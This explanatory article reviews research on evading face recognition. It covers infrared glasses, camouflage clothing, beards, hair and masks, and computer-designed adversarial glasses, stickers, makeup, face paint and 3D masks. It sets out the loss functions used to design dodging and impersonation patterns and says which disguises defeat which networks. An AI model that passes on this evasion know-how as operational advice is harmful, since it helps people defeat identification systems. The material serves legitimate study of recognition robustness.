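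In May 2026 Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* presented these detection figures as new, though they date from 2022. It also said that a mask or a tilted head would also make the attack succeed, which the table doesn't support. The article covered a follow-up by Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, which reprints the 2022 detection results and adds a method for detecting the shirts.

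### Infrared light

Camera sensors can pick up near-infrared light, which people can't see. Many security cameras filter it out by day, but at night they remove the filter and light the scene with infrared lamps. A person wearing infrared LEDs can therefore create a glare around the face that the camera records but bystanders don't see.

Researchers in Japan built an early version, the Privacy Visor, by mounting strong infrared LEDs on a pair of glasses. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as defeating face detection at any distance, but when Wilber and colleagues uploaded a sample photograph of someone wearing it to Facebook, the site found the face. That one photograph rules out the claim that the visor works at any distance, though it can't show how often the visor fails.

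Other glasses reflect or block infrared light. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* (2026) describes a test by the news site 404 Media of ID Guard lenses, sold by the eyewear company Zenni. The wearer couldn't unlock an iPhone with Face ID, which uses infrared, and the eyes looked black in infrared photographs. But the wearer could still be identified in an ordinary daylight photograph and searched for in a face database. The lenses would therefore not protect the wearer from a police camera that uses visible light.

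The German label Urban Privacy has put infrared LEDs around the hood of an experimental coat, the Urban Ghost. At best it would work against night-vision cameras, and the glare would be obvious to anyone watching the screen.

### Clothing sold as camouflage

Much of the research behind patterned clothing concerns person detection, in which software draws a box around a whole body. Nguyen and colleagues describe a printed patch, 40 centimetres square, that hid people from such a detector. In another experiment, a T-shirt designed to allow for wrinkles and movement fooled the detector YOLOv2 in 74% of digital tests and 57% of physical ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such patches easily fail when the camera isn't directly in front of the wearer.

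Clothing that hides the wearer from a person detector doesn't prevent a face search, because a face detector can scan the same picture for faces without first finding a body. The clothing could help if a system looked for faces only inside the boxes drawn by a person detector, or if police searched footage for people by build or clothes. A buyer normally can't find out how the cameras they pass are set up.

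| Product | What it targets | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| noRecognition shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters | Person detection | Its maker, on eleven detection systems |
| Cap_able knitwear | Person detection | The company, on versions of YOLO |
| Urban Privacy's Faception shirts and hoodies | Face detection and recognition, using printed false faces | No known independent test |

Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, unveiled noRecognition, a line of patterned clothing, in August 2026. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that a computer bred the patterns over about 31 million attempts, and that 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for the clothes by 4 September. Swearingen distinguishes person detection from facial recognition. He had tried shirts covered in human faces and abandoned them as a dead end, which is a bad sign for products that rely on false faces,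 though he was trying to hide the body rather than the face.

Cap_able, an Italian label, says that YOLO has mistaken people wearing its knitwear for animals. Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak* gives prices from €560 for Cap_able's tops and €35 for Urban Privacy's T-shirts. It also cites researcher Jennifer Bell as saying that such products have not been independently tested in the real world. The companies' claims therefore give buyers little reason to expect protection from a police face search.

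According to Bluewin's *These clothes are meant to protect us from total surveillance*, the designers value the clothes more as visible protest than as protection, and Harvey regards technical camouflage as a stopgap. A pattern that defeats the detector on the day offers no protection if the police keep the video and search it years later with better software.

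## Hair, beards, makeup and other everyday changes

A new haircut or beard will not usually stop a modern network from matching a clear picture of a face to an old mugshot. A new hair colour probably won't either, though the evidence on colour is indirect. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame have measured how hair and beards change similarity scores. The changes are small compared with the gap between same-person and stranger scores, so they matter most when dim light or a turned head has already brought the score close to the threshold. A new hairstyle can still mislead people. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), volunteers rejected genuine pictures of a suspect whose hair had changed.

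### Hair beside the face and hair across it

Cutting off a ponytail doesn't change a person's match score, because the ponytail is outside the square image of the face that the network compares. Cutting a fringe or hair that hangs over the cheeks can change the score, because it uncovers part of the face.

Bhatta and colleagues tested how the amount of visible hair affects face matching, using MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs with even lighting and plain backgrounds. Their version held about 127,000 pictures of Black and white men and women. They compared pictures of white women in which hair filled less than 25% of the image with others in which it filled more than 50%. Two pictures of the same woman scored lower on average when one came from each group. Pairs with little hair in both pictures scored highest.

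If a person's mugshot shows hair hanging over the cheeks, cutting that hair short should lower the similarity score against that mugshot. It also gives the police a clearer view of the face for later searches. Bhatta and colleagues plotted the shift in scores but did not convert it into a miss rate, so their study doesn't show how often such a haircut would defeat a search.

Their main question was why face recognition makes more errors on women. They suspected hair, so they removed all pictures of bald or bearded people, then paired each remaining picture of a woman with one of a man whose hair covered almost the same part of the square. To measure the gap between the sexes they used d-prime, which is the distance between the averages of two sets of scores, divided by their typical spread:

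d′ = (average₁ − average₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

The two values of s are the standard deviations, which describe how widely each set of scores varies. A d′ of 0 means that men and women have the same average score. Matching the hair left few pictures, 2,127 of each sex for Black people and 684 for white people. Bhatta and colleagues therefore also drew 1,000 random samples of the same size, to see whether a smaller set could have closed the gap by chance. These are the results for ArcFace:

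| Scores compared between men and women | Gap in all pictures | Gap after matching hair | Gap in random samples (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people, pairs of strangers | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.503 ± 0.019 |
| Black people, pairs of the same person | 0.283 | 0.003 | 0.305 ± 0.147 |
| White people, pairs of strangers | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.235 ± 0.030 |
| White people, pairs of the same person | 0.208 | 0.004 | 0.402 ± 0.252 |

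Bhatta and colleagues conclude that hairstyle explains nearly all of the gender gap. The first row strongly supports this, because the matched value is almost 20 standard deviations below the random average. The same-person rows support it much less, with matched values only about 2 and 1.6 standard deviations below the random average. Bhatta and colleagues warn that some of these results depend on very few pairs. Same-person scores determine whether an evader escapes, so the study shows the effect of hair on false matches more clearly than its effect on misses.

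### What a beard does to the score

A beard covers the jaw and often surrounds the mouth, and the network uses both areas. Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* that a border officer can ask a traveller to take off a mask but not to shave.

Earlier studies disagreed about beards. A 2004 study, which predates the current kind of network, found that software performed better when only one of the two pictures being compared showed facial hair. A 2019 study tested five modern networks and concluded that they could handle beards. These studies mostly sorted faces into a few broad classes, such as beard or no beard, which puts stubble and a full beard in the same group.

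Ozturk and colleagues instead measured how much of each picture facial hair covered. They outlined the facial hair by hand in 2,550 photographs, trained a program on most of them to do the same, and ran it on about 91,500 MORPH pictures of 17,674 Black and white men. They counted a man as clean-shaven if facial hair filled less than 0.1% of the picture, and used two minimums for heavy facial hair, 10% and 15%.

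Two pictures of the same man scored lower the more the amount of his facial hair differed between them. Among white men, a clean-shaven picture paired with one showing at least 10% facial hair scored 0.67 on average, while two pictures that both had at least 15% scored 0.74. A coarser study, *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023), also found lower scores for pairs with different beards across several ethnic groups. Its evidence for Asian men was limited because over 75% of their pictures were clean-shaven.

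A drop of 0.07 rarely defeats the software on pictures like these. Ozturk and colleagues found that, at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches were equally common, each happened in only about one comparison in 20,000. That rate covers all the pairs, including those in which a man had grown or shaved off a beard.

The same d′ formula can also measure the effect by comparing same-person scores with strangers' scores, in which case a higher value means better recognition. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced through balancing*, tested AdaFace, another widely used network, after training it on 12 million pictures. The lowest d′ was 7.95, for white men with one clean-shaven and one bearded picture, and the highest was 11.01, for Black men with facial hair in both.

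If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold sits halfway between their averages, a d′ of 7.95 means one miss in about 28,000 comparisons. At a stricter threshold of the kind a police watchlist needs, with one false match in ten million comparisons, the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 0.3%. This is only a rough estimate, because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly and street pictures are much worse than mugshots. It suggests that a man who relies on a new beard alone will nearly always fail to hide.

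Even the measured drop may overstate the effect of the beard itself, because some of it could come from age. MORPH's creators collected it for research on ageing, so a man with a beard in one picture and none in the other may also be several years older in one of them. Ozturk and colleagues don't report adjusting for the time between two pictures.

### Strangers who share a style

A new style can also make a person look more like someone else. Bhatta and colleagues found that similarity scores for pairs of different Black men were higher on average when both men were bald than when neither was, and lowest when only one was. Beards have a similar effect, large enough to change how often the software makes a false match.

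In 2023, Ozturk and colleagues set one threshold for all white men, meant to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons. The actual rate was about 10 in 10,000 when both men had heavy facial hair, and 0.39 in 10,000 when one was clean-shaven and the other had a heavy beard.

If a hypothetical watchlist held 100 heavily bearded white men and the comparisons were independent, a heavily bearded passer-by who wasn't on the list would have about a 10% chance of setting off a false alert (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A clean-shaven one would have about a 0.4% chance. A wanted man who grows a beard to avoid matching his own clean-shaven mugshot could therefore match a bearded stranger's photograph and still attract officers.

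Moustaches affect similarity scores between strangers more than their size suggests. In *Facial Hair Area in Face Recognition Across Demographics*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared strangers who shared one of three styles: a moustache alone, a chin beard alone, or a beard from one side of the jaw to the other with no moustache. Pairs with moustaches scored highest in most of the groups tested.

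Few men wear some of these styles, so Wu and colleagues also drew artificial facial hair onto clean-shaven pictures. The moustache raised scores between strangers the most, even though the chin beard covered more than twice as many pixels and the side-to-side beard more than 4.5 times as many. Adding the same style to two pictures of the same man hardly changed his score. Wu and colleagues think networks rely more on the centre of the face than on its edges. If so, that would also help explain why a haircut matters so little, since most of the hair in the square lies along its edges.

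### More beards in the training pictures

Networks might handle beards badly because their training data included too few of them. In a 2024 test of this idea, Ozturk and colleagues compared networks trained on 120,000, 500,000, 4 million and 12 million pictures. Larger training sets improved recognition for every combination of shaved and bearded faces, but the gap between the best and worst combinations grew.

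They then controlled the share of bearded pictures in the training data. They found 5,000 men in a large public collection who each had 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded pictures. From these they built 13 training sets with the same men and the same number of pictures, ranging from all clean-shaven to all bearded, and added the same 60,000 pictures of women to each. They trained a network on each set five times. The table gives the average d′ for white men; a higher d′ means better recognition.

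| Men's training pictures | Both test pictures clean-shaven | One bearded | Both bearded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| Half and half | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| All bearded | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 |

The balanced set improved recognition of men who had changed their beard, but that remained the hardest case. The gap between the best and worst columns was about the same as with all clean-shaven pictures. For Black men, however, the hardest case with balanced training was two clean-shaven pictures (5.18) and the easiest was two bearded ones (6.00). So a test can make the software look better on one race than another just because of how many bearded men it includes.

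Adding artificial beards to the training pictures didn't remove the gap either, though some versions improved recognition slightly. Ozturk and colleagues pasted real beards from other photographs onto clean-shaven pictures, and in a separate test filled the beard area with random pixels.

Wu and colleagues report more success. They raised the share of moustaches in two large training sets by removing many pictures without them, and say this cut the accuracy difference between facial hairstyles by over 40%. Most of the differences among white men shrank, but with one training set the difference between strangers with moustaches and strangers with chin beards grew from 0.31 to 0.38.

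Wu and colleagues looked at pairs in which both men wore the same style, while Ozturk and colleagues included pairs in which only one picture showed a beard. An evader who grows or shaves a beard creates the second kind of pair, so the 2024 Ozturk study is the better guide to evasion. Its controlled networks learned from far fewer pictures than a commercial product would, but its comparison of larger training sets suggests that more pictures alone won't close the gap.

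### A threshold that depends on the beard

In a 2023 paper, Ozturk and colleagues proposed changing the threshold instead of the network. Their program measures the facial hair in both pictures and applies a threshold chosen for that combination. They tried three combinations: both men clean-shaven, one clean-shaven and one with heavy facial hair, and both with very heavy facial hair. They used half of the men to set each threshold so that it allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons, then tested it on the other half.

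| False matches per 10,000 comparisons | Black men, one threshold | Black men, variable threshold | White men, one threshold | White men, variable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 2.55 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| One clean-shaven, one heavy facial hair | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| Both very heavy facial hair | 3.61 | 0.96 | 10.01 | 1.21 |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 10.7 | 1.8 | 25.9 | 1.3 |

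The last row gives Ozturk and colleagues' averages over five random splits of the men. The figure for Black men with the variable threshold uses only three splits, because the other two produced no false matches in one group.

The variable threshold makes growing or shaving a beard less useful for evasion because the software accepts a lower score when only one of the two pictures shows a beard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the usual threshold is 0.45 and the threshold for such pairs is 0.41. In a poor picture, a wanted man with a beard in his mugshot would score 0.47 if he still had it and 0.43 if he had shaved. Under the usual threshold, shaving would prevent a match. With the variable threshold, the software would detect that only the mugshot shows a beard, apply 0.41 and report a match.

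For white men, the method probably makes up for only part of the drop in score. When one picture in a pair showed a beard, their same-person scores fell but scores between strangers stayed much the same, so the threshold can't fall far without letting in false matches. Ozturk and colleagues say the method makes evasion harder, but their table gives only false match rates, not how many misses the method prevents. The method also doesn't help with a ranked list that has no threshold, unless the software adjusts the scores.

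Another practical problem is that the program was much less accurate on light stubble than on longer beards. Even when two people marked the same pictures by hand, the areas they marked overlapped by only 78%. Ozturk and colleagues also set separate thresholds for Black and white men. Street camera footage isn't labelled with a passer-by's race, so an operator would have to let software guess it or use a compromise threshold that fits neither group as well.

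### Medical masks

A medical mask hides far more of the face than a beard does, and the COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a reason to measure its effect. NIST first tested algorithms that vendors had submitted before the pandemic (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*). Some did very badly, and slides from the same year show one algorithm whose miss rate rose from 1% to 43% when the person wore a mask in the new picture (NIST, 2020).

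NIST published a second study in November 2020, after some vendors had adapted their products. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) tested 152 algorithms, 65 of them new, on 6.2 million images. It compared photographs from immigration applications with border photographs on which a program had drawn masks.

At a threshold allowing one false match in 100,000 comparisons, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks. With the mask that covered the most, about 70% of the face, they failed to match about 5%. Some otherwise competitive algorithms failed to match between 10% and 40%.

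Misses were more common the higher the mask sat on the face. For the median newer algorithm, they were about 6 times as common as without a mask when the nose was uncovered, 20 times when the mask was in the usual position, and 30 times when it reached almost to the eyes. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many misses as rounder ones. Many algorithms also made more errors with black or red masks than with white or light blue ones, and NIST didn't know why.

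A mask helps an evader more consistently than poor light or a bad angle, because the light or angle may improve in the next frame but the mask stays on. Ngan and colleagues similarly note that a second attempt may not help a traveller who fails a check if the algorithm consistently fails on masks.

Masks can also increase false matches, much as beards do. When both pictures showed masked faces, as they might if police compared images from different security cameras, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches. When a masked face was compared with an unmasked stored photograph, as would normally happen in a police search of mugshots, false matches usually fell slightly.

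Two algorithms, one from Idemia and one from Pensees, kept roughly the same false match rate in every combination. Ngan and colleagues describe how a system could do this by storing one embedding for the whole face and another for the area around the eyes, then comparing only the eye areas if either picture shows a mask. Like the beard-dependent threshold, this method detects the change and adjusts the comparison to it.

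The NIST study is limited as evidence about police cameras because the masks were digital drawings in plain colours, the people were mostly facing the camera, and the software made only one-to-one comparisons.

A study for the US Department of Homeland Security tested 60 combinations of cameras and matching software on 582 volunteers, with and without real masks, in a setting like an airport. Without masks, the median combination identified about 93% of people and the best about 100%, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers*. With masks, the median combination identified 77% and the best 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*.

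The effect of masks differed by race. Without masks, a third of the systems identified at least 95% of people in every racial group, according to Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races*. With masks, even the best systems fell short of 95% for Black volunteers.

Later algorithms do much better. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, by Neurotechnology, a vendor that takes part in NIST's tests, reports that as of December 2023 the best algorithm missed 0.60% of people in digital masks and 0.13% of people without them. The company gives the false match rate as one in a million, which is stricter than in the 2020 study, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a stricter threshold should cause more misses, so the improvement is real unless the company has misstated the rate. On good pictures of cooperative people, masks now rarely defeat the best algorithms.

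### Hair colour, makeup, glasses, age and surgery

The Notre Dame researchers did not compare photographs of people before and after they dyed their hair. In the closest experiment, Wu and colleagues drew artificial facial hair on men's faces in five ways: in black, in white, in the man's average skin colour, in his average head-hair colour, and with a sample of real beard. When the colour stood out from the skin, the position of the hair on the face mattered more than its colour or the area it covered. The moustache effect grew as the difference in brightness between hair and skin increased, so dyeing a moustache might change a score slightly. Dyeing the hair on the head mostly affects the edge of the square face crop or nothing in it, so there is little reason to expect it to work as a disguise, though this is an inference from beards and not a measured result.

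The evidence on ordinary makeup is also indirect. Bhatta and colleagues describe an earlier study of MORPH that looked at makeup, head angle, expression and hair on the forehead as possible reasons for the gender gap in accuracy. Men and women differed on all four, but balancing the test pictures for them, separately or together, didn't make the software equally accurate for both sexes. This suggests that makeup isn't the main cause of the gap in mugshot-style pictures, but it doesn't show how much heavy makeup lowers a particular person's score. Bhatta and colleagues note that celebrity photographs, which many researchers use, probably contain more makeup than mugshots do.

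NIST's November 2020 study did not examine the effect of glasses, although some people in its photographs wore them. Dark glasses hide the area that mask-tolerant software depends on most, so the software has very little to compare when someone wears them with a mask. Results for masks alone are not enough to predict how well the software would work in that case, or the effect of a hat, which may shade the eyes as well as cover the forehead.

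Age and cosmetic surgery alter the face itself rather than cover it. Neither Ozturk and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured them separately, so the figures for beards don't show how well a 15-year-old mugshot matches the same person's face today, or how surgery on the nose or jaw affects matching.

The table lists what researchers measured for each change, with the year of the study or of the results.

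| Change | Measured effect | Software tested | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair covers the face in one picture but not the other | Lower same-person scores for white women, with no miss rate given | ArcFace | 2022 |
| Beard grown or shaved off | Average same-person score of 0.67 for white men, against 0.74 with heavy beards in both pictures | ArcFace and AdaFace | 2023 |
| Two strangers with heavy beards | About 26 times as many false matches as when one is clean-shaven, for white men | ArcFace and AdaFace | 2023 |
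| Two strangers with moustaches | Higher scores than for strangers sharing a larger beard, in most groups | ArcFace and MagFace | 2024 |
| Drawn-on mask covering about 70% of the face | Misses rise from about 0.3% to about 5% | Best algorithms in NIST's test | 2020 |
| Drawn-on masks, later software | Misses rise from 0.13% to 0.60%, by a vendor's account | Best algorithms in NIST's test | 2023 |
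| Real mask | Median identification falls from about 93% to 77%, and the best from about 100% to 96% | 60 camera and software combinations | 2020 |
| Ordinary makeup | Balancing for it did not close the gender gap; effect on one person's score not measured | Networks tested on MORPH | 2020 |
| Sunglasses or a hat | Effect on matching not measured in NIST's mask study or the Notre Dame studies | None | None |
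| Dyed hair | Not measured in the Notre Dame studies; artificial beard colours are the nearest test | ArcFace and MagFace | 2024 |
| Ageing or cosmetic surgery | Not measured separately in the Notre Dame beard studies | None | None |

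## Glasses, patches and makeup designed by computer

A program can design a pattern by adjusting it repeatedly until the similarity score stops falling. This gives the wearer some control over how far the score falls, which a beard or surgical mask does not. In tests on digital images, such patterns often defeat recognition completely. Fewer tests have had people wear the patterns in front of a camera. The results of those tests are less clear, and very few of them used images like those from police cameras.

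### How a program designs the pattern

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, so anyone with a copy can work out how making any one pixel slightly redder or darker would change the similarity score. Together, these effects are called the gradient. A program changes every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this many times.

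A wearer can alter only what the item covers. The program therefore uses a grid M, with 1 for each dot under the glasses or sticker and 0 everywhere else. If x is a photograph of the wearer and p is the pattern, the altered picture is:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

A dodging attack looks for the pattern p that makes this sum as small as possible:

average over t of similarity(t(x′), a) + α · roughness(p) + β · unprintability(p)

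Here a is another photograph of the wearer, and t is one simulated change in pose, light or the position of the item. The designer chooses the weights α and β. Raising them gives a pattern that prints better and looks less busy, but usually hides the wearer less well. Wang and colleagues give a sum of this form for attacks that use glasses.

Without the roughness term, neighbouring dots tend to differ sharply, and printers and cameras blur such detail. Researchers call the term total variation. It compares each dot with the one below it and the one to its right:

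roughness(p) = Σ √((p[i, j] − p[i+1, j])² + (p[i, j] − p[i, j+1])²)

A patch in one plain colour scores 0. A dot of brightness 0.9 next to two dots of 0.1 adds √(0.64 + 0.64), or about 1.13.

The unprintability term penalises colours that a screen can show but a printer can't make. For each dot, it multiplies the differences between the dot's colour and every printable colour. If the dot matches a printable colour, one difference is 0, so the dot's penalty is 0. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, replaced this penalty with a small network that predicts how a colour will look after printing and photographing. In a test on three wearers, this lowered the similarity scores from 0.29, 0.38 and 0.19 to 0.22, 0.32 and 0.16.

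Averaging over t, a method called Expectation Over Transformation, makes the pattern work from more than one angle. The program simulates many conditions and looks for a pattern that does well across them. Zheng and colleagues found that some conditions are much harder than others, so their program starts with the easy ones and gradually adds the rest. A pattern that fails in one condition out of ten may still have a good average, but if a camera films the wearer in all ten, the software gets one frame in which the pattern fails.

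None of these terms makes a pattern look like ordinary glasses, a quality that is hard to express as a formula. For their 2018 glasses, Sharif and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One generates glasses designs, and the other, trained on pictures of real glasses, learns to distinguish them from real designs. The first network is rewarded both for designs that pass as real and for lowering the wearer's score.

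An impersonation attack replaces a with b, a photograph of the person to be imitated, and reverses the sign:

−(average over t of similarity(t(x′), b)) + α · roughness(p) + β · unprintability(p)

Making this sum small makes the similarity to b large. Impersonation is harder than dodging because the pattern has to outweigh the evidence of the wearer's identity from the uncovered part of the face, in favour of one particular stranger, whereas dodging only requires spoiling that evidence.

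### Glasses, hats and stickers

Sharif and colleagues' 2016 glasses, on which the Belfer report relied, set the model for later work. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) gives the glasses' success rates as up to 97% for dodging and 75% for impersonation. The networks in those tests chose from a short fixed list of people. In the paper's comparison for its own impersonation test, which used digital pictures of celebrities, the glasses method succeeded 9.1% of the time.

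The 2018 version made the glasses look better, but it still attacked small networks. Zheng and colleagues report that the glasses method failed when Komkov and Petiushko tried it on ArcFace, which was trained on millions of pictures.

Komkov and Petiushko's AdvHat (2020) was a printed rectangle on the front of a hat. They designed it to attack ArcFace's embeddings directly and simulated how paper bends around a head. Ten people tested it, but in only 128 pictures, all with the same facial expression. The researchers also did not account for the difference between colours on a screen and on paper.

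Zheng and colleagues designed PadvFace, a rectangular sticker that covers much of the forehead. The design corrected for colour, and later also for lighting and expression. Each of ten people wore a sticker computed for them with a copy of the ArcFace model under attack. They sat still, 50 centimetres from a phone camera that moved on a rail, so the camera was never more than 5 degrees to either side of their faces. The whole study used 5,880 pictures.

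In the main comparison, the average similarity between a wearer and their own photograph fell from 0.92 without a sticker to 0.31 with one. The average with AdvHat was 0.38 in the same test. One wearer's score fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while the least successful wearer scored 0.51. In the impersonation test, the sticker raised the average similarity to a chosen stranger from 0.09 to 0.30.

Zheng and colleagues reported scores instead of success rates because a success rate depends on the threshold. Their individual scores show how much the rate changes with the threshold. The thresholds below are illustrative, and each count uses a wearer's average score.

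| Threshold | Wearers who avoid their own photograph | Wearers who match the chosen stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.30 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.20 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A high threshold therefore helps a dodger and hinders an impersonator.

The sticker may not keep its wearer off a ranked list. Wearers still scored 0.31 on average against their own photographs, while pairs of different people without stickers scored 0.20 at most in this small test. The wearer's photograph might well stay at the top of the list in a small gallery, but some strangers would probably score above it in a gallery of millions.

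Expressions also affect the score, and people in the street change theirs as they talk, chew and yawn. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, one person wearing a sticker designed without allowing for expressions scored 0.50 with a neutral face and 0.65 with an open mouth. A sticker that allowed for expressions lowered these scores to 0.46 and 0.54.

The starting score of 0.92 is unusually high because the researchers took the reference photographs at the same sessions. A wanted man's mugshot may be years old, so his score would start lower and would not have to fall as far to avoid a match. He would also lack the copy of the network and the reference photograph that Zheng and colleagues used to compute the stickers.

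### Makeup and face paint

A large sticker on the forehead attracts attention, and a guard can tell someone to remove a hat. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues used ordinary cosmetics instead in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021). Their program finds the part of the face that most influences the score, and they add digital makeup there in everyday colours. They repeat this until the network no longer recognises the person, and a makeup artist then copies the result onto the real face.

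The researchers computed the makeup on one network, FaceNet, and tested it on another, ArcFace, so the attack had to transfer from one network to the other. Ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, each walked down a corridor past two cameras three times, once without makeup, once with the computed makeup and once, as a control, with random makeup of about the same intensity.

| Makeup | Share of frames in which the software recognised the person |
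|---|---|
| None | 47.57% |
| Random | 33.73% |
| Computed | 1.22% |

This is the best evidence that a computed disguise can work on people walking past a camera, even without access to the software under attack. The control shows that most of the effect came from the computation. Random makeup cut recognition of one woman from 34.74% of frames to 4.39%, but the software recognised three other people slightly more often with it than without any makeup, so some of the differences between walks are probably due to chance.

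The system was also easy to escape. Guetta and colleagues counted a frame as a match only if its cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, was at most 0.42. This required a similarity of about 0.58. That is strict for corridor video, since good mugshots of men who had grown or shaved a beard averaged 0.67 in the Notre Dame tests. The strict threshold would help explain why the software recognised bare faces in fewer than half the frames. A looser threshold would have recognised more people in all three conditions.

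The system also raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames. Without makeup, it identified every participant. Judging by the individual percentages, with the computed makeup it recognised eight of the 20 in at least one frame, including one man in about six frames. If recognition in one frame had been enough for an alert, the makeup would have failed for those eight.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, March 2026) presents simple geometric face paint that isn't meant to look natural and that anyone could apply in five to ten minutes. Earlier methods usually computed a separate pattern for each wearer. This one looks for a single pattern that works on every face, and it describes the pattern with a few numbers instead of thousands of dots.

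The researchers first used an image generator to add the paint to 92 photographs of 32 people. They then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs. Some of them wore a random pattern as a control at one stage and a computed pattern at another. The table shows the share of comparisons each network judged correctly, for some of the ten networks tested.

| Network | Bare face | Random paint, real faces | Computed paint, image generator | Computed paint, real faces |
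|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 48.7% | 94.1% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

On real faces, the best pattern caused about one error in five comparisons. Random paint accounted for roughly a quarter of that loss in accuracy. The older FaceNet networks lost the most accuracy, while the larger and newer ones kept more than 90%. TransFace and SwinFace are transformers, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of a picture.

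The researchers computed this pattern on TransFace itself. TransFace was correct on only half of the comparisons using generated pictures, but on 90.7% of the real ones. Lack of access to the model therefore can't explain the whole gap between simulation and reality. Something about the move to real skin, paint and cameras weakened the attack.

The photographs also made dodging difficult, because Borsukiewicz and colleagues took all the pictures of each person on one day, in high quality and even light. The paint moved the scores towards the threshold but didn't always push them past it, so it might work more often with an old mugshot, a poor video frame or the stricter threshold used for a very large gallery. Several volunteers said Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they wore the paint, but the researchers didn't test this under controlled conditions.

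They recommend the paint for people at protests who want to make mass surveillance more expensive. For someone who wants to avoid identification altogether, they say covering the face is usually simpler and works better.

### Masks, printed faces and projected light

A printed mask covers part of the face and also carries a computed pattern. Wei and colleagues describe *Adversarial Mask* (2022), which places one pattern on a fabric mask and is meant to work for any wearer. Its designers simulated the mask on a three-dimensional model of the face and computed the pattern on several networks at once, to exploit weaknesses the networks share. Wang and colleagues consider masks better for dodging recognition than for impersonation, since a mask hides the nose and mouth but leaves little room to imitate someone else's features.

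Plain masks already cause some misses, so tests of patterned masks need to measure how many more the pattern causes. They also need to use recent software, because much of an attack's success against a network that wasn't trained to handle masks may come from the mask itself.

Software that checks whether a real face is in front of the camera can also detect that these items are flat. AT3D (2023) uses a 3D-printed piece that the attacker wears on the face. The program that designs it adjusts a small set of numbers describing a face's shape and texture, rather than every point on the piece's surface. This keeps the result face-like and helps it work against software it wasn't designed to fool.

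Wei and colleagues report that AT3D got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phone systems and two access control systems. This is the strongest result against commercial products among the attacks covered here. But phones and access control systems check one nearby, cooperative person, so these results don't show that someone could walk past a watchlist camera unrecognised. The piece also needs specialised printing and a precise fit, and a nearby police officer would almost certainly notice it.

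Attacks that use light leave nothing on the face to remove. Some project a computed pattern onto the skin, while others flicker a lamp too quickly for people to notice, which disturbs cameras that record a picture line by line. Newer projection work models how skin reflects light and how the camera processes the picture. Wang and colleagues still rate visible-light attacks low for transferring to other recognition models and for working on different wearers, and high for difficulty and cost. The equipment also has to stay aimed at a moving face or near the camera, which is impractical for a pedestrian.

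*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, October 2026) uses Pepper's Ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion in which a transparent surface reflects the image of someone who isn't there. The attack reflects another person's face into the camera's view, so that the camera records a blend of that face and the attacker's. It needs no model, no computation for a particular victim and nothing on the attacker's skin.

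Fitzsimmons and Czajka displayed photographs of 100 people on a laptop and re-photographed them from within 36 inches (about 90 centimetres), instead of photographing live people. They argue that this makes the test easier to repeat and that experiments with live people would lead to the same conclusions. The second claim is doubtful, because live people move and have depth, unlike pictures on a screen.

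The researchers tested five openly available networks, with a threshold that allowed false matches in 5% of comparisons. The software matched the blend to the reflected face in 0.5% to 9.3% of frames, depending on the network. It still matched the blend to the original person in 37% to 62% of frames. With ArcFace, it also matched the blend to a third person, who was in neither picture, in 25% of frames.

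A 5% false match rate is far too high for police work. In a gallery of 10,000 people, each search would return about 500 strangers. When Fitzsimmons and Czajka lowered the false match rate to 1%, which is still very loose, the highest rate for the reflected face fell to 7.3%.

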